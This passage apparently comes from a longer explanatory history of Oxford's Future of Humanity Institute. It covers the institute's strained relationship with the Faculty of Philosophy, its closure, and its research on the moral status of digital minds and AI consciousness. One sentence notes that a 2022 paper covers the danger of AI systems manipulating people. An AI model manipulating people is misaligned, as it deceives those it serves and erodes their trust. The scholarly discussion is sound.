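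Sandberg admits that FHI made several bad mistakes in communicating with other parts of the University because it misjudged how people would take what it said. He also thinks the institute "somewhat failed" to replace its early informal structure as it grew. He recommends that similar groups find friendly people inside the host institution who can explain each side to the other. His account closely matches Cotton-Barratt's criticism, although he blames the institute as a whole rather than singling out Bostrom.

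Bostrom contributed to the trouble by trying to free his researchers from ordinary academic duties and by guarding his own time just as carefully. Singh told Ough that she had knocked on his door only seven or eight times in five years. This concentration may have helped him write *Superintelligence*, but an institute with about 40 staff and a nervous host needed a director, or a trusted deputy, who spent time with the Faculty.

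### What counted as good work

Niel Bowerman, FHI's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, told Ough that the Faculty cared about well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". A don from another department had the impression that the philosophers did not think much of FHI. This is second-hand, but it is one of the few comments from anyone at Oxford outside the institute.

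Large philanthropic gifts removed much of the early pressure on FHI to produce work that other scholars recognised. They also gave FHI and the Faculty less reason to understand each other, and by then most of FHI's staff were not philosophers. In the discussion of Sandberg's report, Cotton-Barratt suggested that FHI had drawn on Oxford's prestige and would eventually give back more than it had taken. Even if he is right, the Faculty had to do the administrative work long before it could expect the benefit.

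A difference in values would explain why FHI had few defenders in the Faculty, but the difference had existed for years and cannot by itself explain why the freeze came in 2020. Several former staff told Ough that relations worsened after Chris Timpson became the Faculty's chair in 2018. Bostrom would not discuss individuals, but said he wished he had "pulled the plug" in 2019 or 2020, when new rules and procedures were increasing. Timpson's appointment coincided with FHI's largest grant, the launch of the Research Scholars Programme and a surge in hiring. Any chair might have tightened the rules under those conditions, so the timing is poor evidence of personal hostility.

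FHI also made a risky appeal over the Faculty's head, asking Open Philanthropy to put the case for more autonomy to the vice-chancellor, who runs the University. FHI staff told Ough that this "did not go down well with Oxford". Ough gives no date, but places the appeal before Cotton-Barratt's resignation. If it came after the freeze, it was a response to the quarrel and cannot have started it. Either way, FHI was using its largest donor to put pressure on its employer, and the Faculty could easily have taken this as a threat.

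### The Global Priorities Institute

The Global Priorities Institute is the best available test of these explanations. It shared FHI's Faculty, its building and some of its funders. Yet it kept hiring after FHI had to stop, according to the former employee who described the failed recruitment of January 2021. Ough wrote that it had so far survived the Faculty's bureaucracy, and called it "less zany than FHI and more academically legible". By 2026 it too had left Trajan House.

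The comparison rules out some simple explanations. The University's ordinary rules applied to both institutes, so they cannot have been enough to stop FHI from hiring. A general freeze during the pandemic would also have affected both. The Faculty does not seem to have objected on principle to research on the long-term future or to money from effective altruists.

The two institutes differed in several ways, which makes the comparison hard to interpret. The Global Priorities Institute was younger and did more conventional academic work. Its success could mean that a cooperative institute had little trouble with the Faculty, which would support Ó hÉigeartaigh. It could equally mean that the Faculty was generous to research it recognised as philosophy and obstructive towards everything else, which is closer to Bostrom's view. Some people suggested that the Forethought Foundation had helped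 the Global Priorities Institute get around the Faculty by employing people for it. The former FHI employee doubted this, believing that most or all of the Global Priorities Institute's staff worked for the University.

Timpson and the University mostly did not respond to the former staff's accounts. In its statement on the closure, the University said only that it regularly considers the best structures for research and had decided to close FHI after doing so. The Faculty may have had complaints that FHI's staff never heard or preferred not to repeat.

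Sandberg, Cotton-Barratt and Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had worked at FHI in different roles and partly at different times, all concluded that it had neglected its relationship with the Faculty. Neglect is therefore the best-supported part of the explanation, but it does not show that the freeze was a proportionate response or explain why the Faculty and FHI failed to reach a settlement in more than three years.

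### Failed rescues and closure

FHI's senior staff considered keeping Bostrom in charge of research while a chief executive took over management, which would have answered Cotton-Barratt's main criticism. They also discussed joining one of Oxford's colleges, transferring to the Faculty of Physics, and leaving the University as GovAI had done, though many were reluctant to give up their connection with Oxford. FHI staff suspected that the Faculty of Philosophy had sabotaged the transfer to Physics, but Ough reports no evidence of this.

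The institute meanwhile kept shrinking, and when Singh left in June 2022 it had only as many staff as in 2017. The Faculty replaced her with a part-time administrator. In January 2023 Bostrom published an apology for a racist email he had written in 1996, after learning that a critic was about to release it. The University suspended him during an investigation and barred him from contacting his colleagues. FHI's staff wanted to know what would happen to them, but the University would discuss the institute's future only with its director. In August the University told Bostrom that it did not consider him a racist and accepted that his apology was sincere, and he returned to work.

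According to Sandberg, the Faculty announced in late 2023 that it would not renew the remaining contracts. One researcher, Lewis Hammond, learned of the closure in March 2024 from a University IT worker who had come about his computer. The University closed FHI on 16 April. Bostrom told Ough that the stated reason was a lack of operational capacity to manage the institute. Bostrom had asked whether the email played any part, and the University said it had not.

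## What FHI published in 2021: digital minds and other research

FHI's researchers kept publishing during the hiring freeze, and in these years they paid more attention to digital minds, which run on computers as AI systems or emulated human brains. They asked whether such a mind could be a moral patient, a being whose interests count morally for their own sake, and how humans could share a society with it. According to 80,000 Hours' *Understanding the moral status of digital minds*, people might create many AI systems that can suffer and neglect their welfare, or they might worry about the interests of systems that have none.

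### Super-beneficiaries and super-patients

Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, both members of FHI, assumed in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020) that a suitably designed AI could be conscious and asked what would follow. Their essay circulated as a draft in 2020 and came out in 2021 as a chapter of *Rethinking Moral Status*, an academic collection.

Shulman and Bostrom started from a thought experiment by the philosopher Robert Nozick, who imagined "utility monsters" that gain far more from any sacrifice than others lose by making it. Nozick meant this as an objection to utilitarianism, the view that people should maximise total well-being, because it would require humans to give such a monster everything. Shulman and Bostrom thought the name was insulting to beings that might one day exist, so they replaced it with two terms.

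A super-beneficiary gets far more well-being from the same resources than a human does. A super-patient has a higher moral status than a human, so its interests count for more even when they are no stronger. For example, the same pain would matter more in a super-patient than in a human.

The essay gives only one argument that super-patients are possible, which it takes from the philosopher Shelly Kagan. If humans have moral status because of certain psychological capacities, a mind with more of those capacities could have a higher status. Some philosophers reply that humans have full moral status, which nothing can exceed. Shulman and Bostrom therefore concentrated on super-beneficiaries, which required them to assume only that a digital mind could matter as much as a human.

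### Nine routes to super-beneficiaries

Fast copying is the simplest route. Anyone with enough hardware can duplicate a program exactly, so a digital population could grow as much in a few years as a human one does in centuries. Owners might also delete old minds to make room for better ones. Huge numbers of adult minds could then die young, and they would have a strong claim to longer lives.

Digital minds would probably also take few resources to sustain, since they need no food or housing. In one of the essay's hypothetical examples, the energy that sustains a human for a month could run ten digital minds for a year. Those ten minds would live 120 months in total, so if every month is equally good, the energy produces 120 times as much welfare when it goes to them.

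Speed is another advantage, because with enough hardware a digital mind might think thousands of times faster than a human and fit many years of experience into one. But speed costs money. Suppose, using figures that are not from the essay, that running a mind ten times faster takes ten times the energy. The same budget could then run either one fast mind or ten slow ones for a year, and both would produce ten years of experience. Speed makes more difference to who benefits, because a mind that already exists can gain more life by running faster. That matters to people who think morality is about helping existing individuals and not about creating new ones.

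Other routes depend on what makes a life go well. If it is pleasure, designers could remove the boredom and satiety that limit human enjoyment, and might also create pleasures more intense than any human can feel. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that evolution gave humans stronger pains than pleasures because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal matters nearly as much. A designed mind would not have to share that imbalance.

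If welfare means getting what one wants, designers could create minds that are very easy to satisfy, such as one that wants there to be at least fourteen stars. They might also create minds with extremely strong desires, though according to the essay this is harder to make sense of. Economists describe an agent's preferences with a utility function *u*, but *au* + *b* predicts the same choices for any positive *a*, so choices alone cannot show that one agent wants something more than another does. Giving every agent equal weight avoids the problem, but then a thermostat might count as much as a person.

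Some philosophers think that goods such as knowledge, friendship and moral virtue improve a life regardless of how one feels about them. A digital mind could also have more of these than humans do, and might never do anything wrong. The last route is to change the size of the mind, since human size would be the most efficient only by coincidence. If welfare grows more slowly than the resources needed to run minds as they get bigger, it would be most efficient to build vast numbers of tiny ones. If welfare grows faster, it would be most efficient to build a few giant ones.

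Shulman and Bostrom argue that with so many routes, at least one is likely to work. This is convincing even if people disagree about what welfare is, because most theories of welfare allow some route. It is less convincing to someone who doubts that digital minds could have moral status at all, since all nine routes assume they could.

### How humans and digital minds could both do well

A strict utilitarian would give all resources to the super-beneficiaries and let humanity die out once it was no longer useful. Shulman and Bostrom point out that less extreme principles also cause problems. If a state paid every human and digital mind the same basic income, growth in the number of digital minds would push the payment below what a human needs to survive. If the state instead spent money wherever it did most good, it would fund a year of life for a digital mind before a day for a human. Digital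 minds would also have most of the votes because there would be more of them.

The essay cautions against simply declaring that humans come first, since people have used similar arguments to justify racial oppression. States favour members of their own communities, but digital minds that worked as advisers or assistants might be members too.

Its solution relies on the enormous wealth that digital minds could create. Shulman and Bostrom compare giving everything to humans, giving everything to super-beneficiaries, and giving humans 0.01 per cent and super-beneficiaries the rest. For someone who cares only about total welfare, the split is about 99.99 per cent as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. They suggest that for humans it could be more than 90 per cent as good as keeping everything. If the economy grew a millionfold (an illustrative figure, not theirs), 0.01 per cent of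 it would be 100 times the size of today's economy. People who disagree about morality, or are unsure, would have good reason to accept the split in advance.

The bargain would be harder to maintain because digital minds would outnumber humans and think faster. Shulman and Bostrom argue that states could restrict how digital minds reproduce and vote without discriminating against them, because humans with the same abilities might face similar limits. If people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, governments would surely limit births. If people could copy themselves before an election, they might have to share one vote with their copies.

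They also suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds that want to uphold the arrangement. Many people would object if parents engineered a child's desires like this. The essay argues that programmers have to give a digital mind some preferences anyway, and that such a mind need not have hidden desires that conflict with them. This addresses the worry that the minds would be secretly miserable. It is less convincing about consent, because a being's approval is poor evidence of fairness if its makers engineered it.

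### Objections to the essay

*Summary of 'Sharing the World With Digital Minds'* (Mathers and Arb, 2022) explained the argument to readers of the EA Forum. David Mathers listed eleven criticisms in a companion post, *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*. One was that the essay confuses numbers with efficiency. A large population of digital minds would produce a lot of welfare in total, but this does not show that any of them uses resources better than a human. Mathers is right that fast copying does not by itself make a super-beneficiary. The mistake does little to weaken the essay's argument, because low upkeep costs would make digital minds efficient, and a large population could have strong collective claims in any case.

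Mathers also argued that a fair basic income need not be equal. Disabled people often receive extra benefits because they need more, and humans could receive more than digital minds for the same reason. Mathers set aside the question of whether a state could afford the higher payment while the digital population kept growing.

A more serious criticism concerns the claim that humans could get 90 per cent of the benefit from 0.01 per cent of the resources. Shulman and Bostrom presumably mean that extra wealth matters less and less to people who are already rich, but Mathers complained that they never explain this. In 2003 Bostrom had suggested that people might discover expensive new ways to live much better lives, in which case a tiny share could leave humans far worse off than the essay implies. The compromise does not depend on the exact split, however. Humans could have 1 per cent, a hundred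 times as much, and the outcome would still be about 99 per cent as good for a utilitarian.

Mathers also doubted that one mind could feel more intense pleasure than another, because it is unclear how to compare them. A commenter replied that one could imagine copying a human brain and changing it step by step to strengthen its experiences. Mathers conceded that part of the argument probably failed. Neither Shulman nor Bostrom joined the discussion.

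### Robert Long's programme

Another of Mathers's criticisms concerned a principle from earlier work by Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, which the essay used. Under this principle, two beings with the same abilities and conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of. Mathers pointed out that one could accept this and still deny that digital minds have any interests, by holding that only biological brains are conscious. Shulman and Bostrom had assumed that digital minds could be conscious. FHI's digital minds programme, led by the philosopher Robert Long, looked more closely at how to tell whether they are.

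Sandberg places the start of the programme in FHI's final years but gives no date, and FHI does not seem to have published a list of members. FHI had wanted to recruit in this area for some time, and in an undated advertisement it sought researchers to study which computations are conscious and what moral status digital minds might have. The advertisement lists GovAI as part of FHI, so it probably dates from between 2018 and 2021. Robert Long worked at FHI while completing a doctorate at New York University, according to the Center for AI Safety's page on him. Patrick Butlin, another philosopher of mind, was a colleague.

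The programme's first publications that can be dated are from 2022. *Key questions about artificial sentience* (Long, 2022) set out what researchers would need to know before they could tell engineers how to avoid building AI systems that suffer. Long wanted a precise theory of which computations produce pleasant or unpleasant experiences, but did not expect one within a decade.

Long illustrates the difficulty with a program trained to balance a pole. Engineers can give it zero for success and a negative score for failure, or a positive score for success and zero for failure. Long argues that the program would learn and behave identically either way. It would be strange if it suffered under one scheme and enjoyed itself under the other merely because someone had changed the numbers, so a negative score cannot simply be pain.

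Long also compiled links about LaMDA, a Google language model that one of the company's engineers believed was a person. Future Matters, a newsletter about longtermism, called the collection an excellent summary. In August 2022, *Robert Long on Why You Might Want To Care About Artificial Sentience* (Trazzi 2022), an interview about the affair, still described Long as an FHI research fellow.

Bostrom and Shulman meanwhile wrote a direct successor to their 2021 essay, *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2022). They kept the idea of super-beneficiaries and super-patients but covered many more topics, including consciousness, security and the danger that AI systems might manipulate people. Sandberg describes their aim as a general framework for a future that goes well for both digital and biological beings. It is unclear how much Long's programme contributed to the paper.

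The programme is more clearly connected with *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), because Butlin and Long were the paper's first two authors. According to GESDA's *Patrick Butlin* (2025), Butlin led a team of philosophers, neuroscientists and AI researchers. They took neuroscientific theories of consciousness, worked out which features a conscious system would have under each, and looked for those features in existing AI. Under global workspace theory, for example, a mental state is conscious if the brain makes it available to many of its specialised systems at once. An assessor would therefore check whether an AI system has a component that shares information in this way.

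The team concluded that no AI system of the time was conscious, but saw no obvious technical barriers to building one with the relevant features, according to organism.earth's *Patrick Butlin*. Their method is more informative than asking a chatbot whether it has feelings, but it has the same weaknesses as the theories it relies on. Long had already observed that even the leading theories are vague about what counts as a global workspace. The method also will not persuade anyone who thinks consciousness requires a biological brain.

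Butlin next worked at the Global Priorities Institute. In *Digital Minds*, Mogensen, Saad and Butlin (2024) thought people would probably treat at least some digital minds as mere tools. They cited a 2021 survey in which only about a third of American adults accepted or leaned towards legal personhood for sentient AI. On those figures, human voters would also have been hard to persuade to accept Shulman and Bostrom's compromise.

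Long has since founded Eleos AI, a nonprofit that studies the welfare of AI systems, and MATS's *Patrick Butlin* lists Butlin as senior research lead at Eleos. In *Robert Long on how we're not ready for AI consciousness*, Rodriguez (2026) and Long discussed whether language models might have experiences, human-like or otherwise, and treated the question as open. Rodriguez is a friend of Long's and sits on the board of Eleos. The team's 2023 verdict does not cover the much more capable models of 2026, but researchers can still apply the method to them.

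### Policy work and technical reports

Much of FHI's other work in 2021 was more practical. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience published *Future Proof*, a report by Toby Ord and ten co-authors on how Britain could prepare for extreme risks. The co-authors included Cassidy Nelson, the former research scholar, who worked on biosecurity at FHI. Sandberg says the Paymaster General, a government minister, mentioned the report favourably in a speech.

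The Future of Humanity Institute's *Archived Papers* lists three technical reports for 2021. FHI used this format for work that was too short, technical or unusual for a journal. Ord proposed a "three lines of defence" system for managing risks to the UK. The phrase comes from business, where managers handle the risks in their own area, specialists oversee this work and independent auditors check the whole system.

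Toby Newberry and Ord wrote about a method Bostrom devised for making decisions when one is unsure which moral theory is right. One imagines a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to one's confidence in it, and the delegates bargain. Such a parliament might reach a deal like Shulman and Bostrom's compromise, because delegates who cared most about humans and delegates who cared about total welfare could both get nearly everything they wanted.

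Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for early work on nanotechnology, wrote the third report, about a possible language for intelligent machines. FHI's publication list also includes, near the top, several biosecurity papers by Jonas Sandbrink and others on vaccines, including the safety of vaccines designed to spread by themselves.

### Publications as evidence of FHI's health

These publications show that FHI still had productive researchers and that people outside the institute wanted to work with them. They are much weaker evidence of its condition in 2021, because many of them began earlier. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Gertler 2020) linked to a draft of Shulman and Bostrom's essay on 1 December 2020, so they had done most of the work by about the time the freeze began. In a later draft, they thank Cotton-Barratt and Dafoe, who both left FHI in 2021.

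An article on ethics requirements for AI research has even less to do with who worked at FHI that year. Its first author, Carina Prunkl, had left the Research Scholars Programme in autumn 2020, but the article came out in 2021 and FHI listed it. An institute can lose people for a year or more before it starts publishing less.

A few prolific researchers can also make an institute look busier than it is. Ord lists several other papers from 2021, on subjects including the edges of the universe and population ethics. But Ough writes that FHI's staff felt less and less pressure to publish traditionally, so a short list would not necessarily have meant they were doing little work.

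A count of FHI's technical reports can be misleading. FHI issued one in 2019, when its offices were full, and one in 2020. It issued three in 2021 and three in 2022, the year its staff fell back to the 2017 level.
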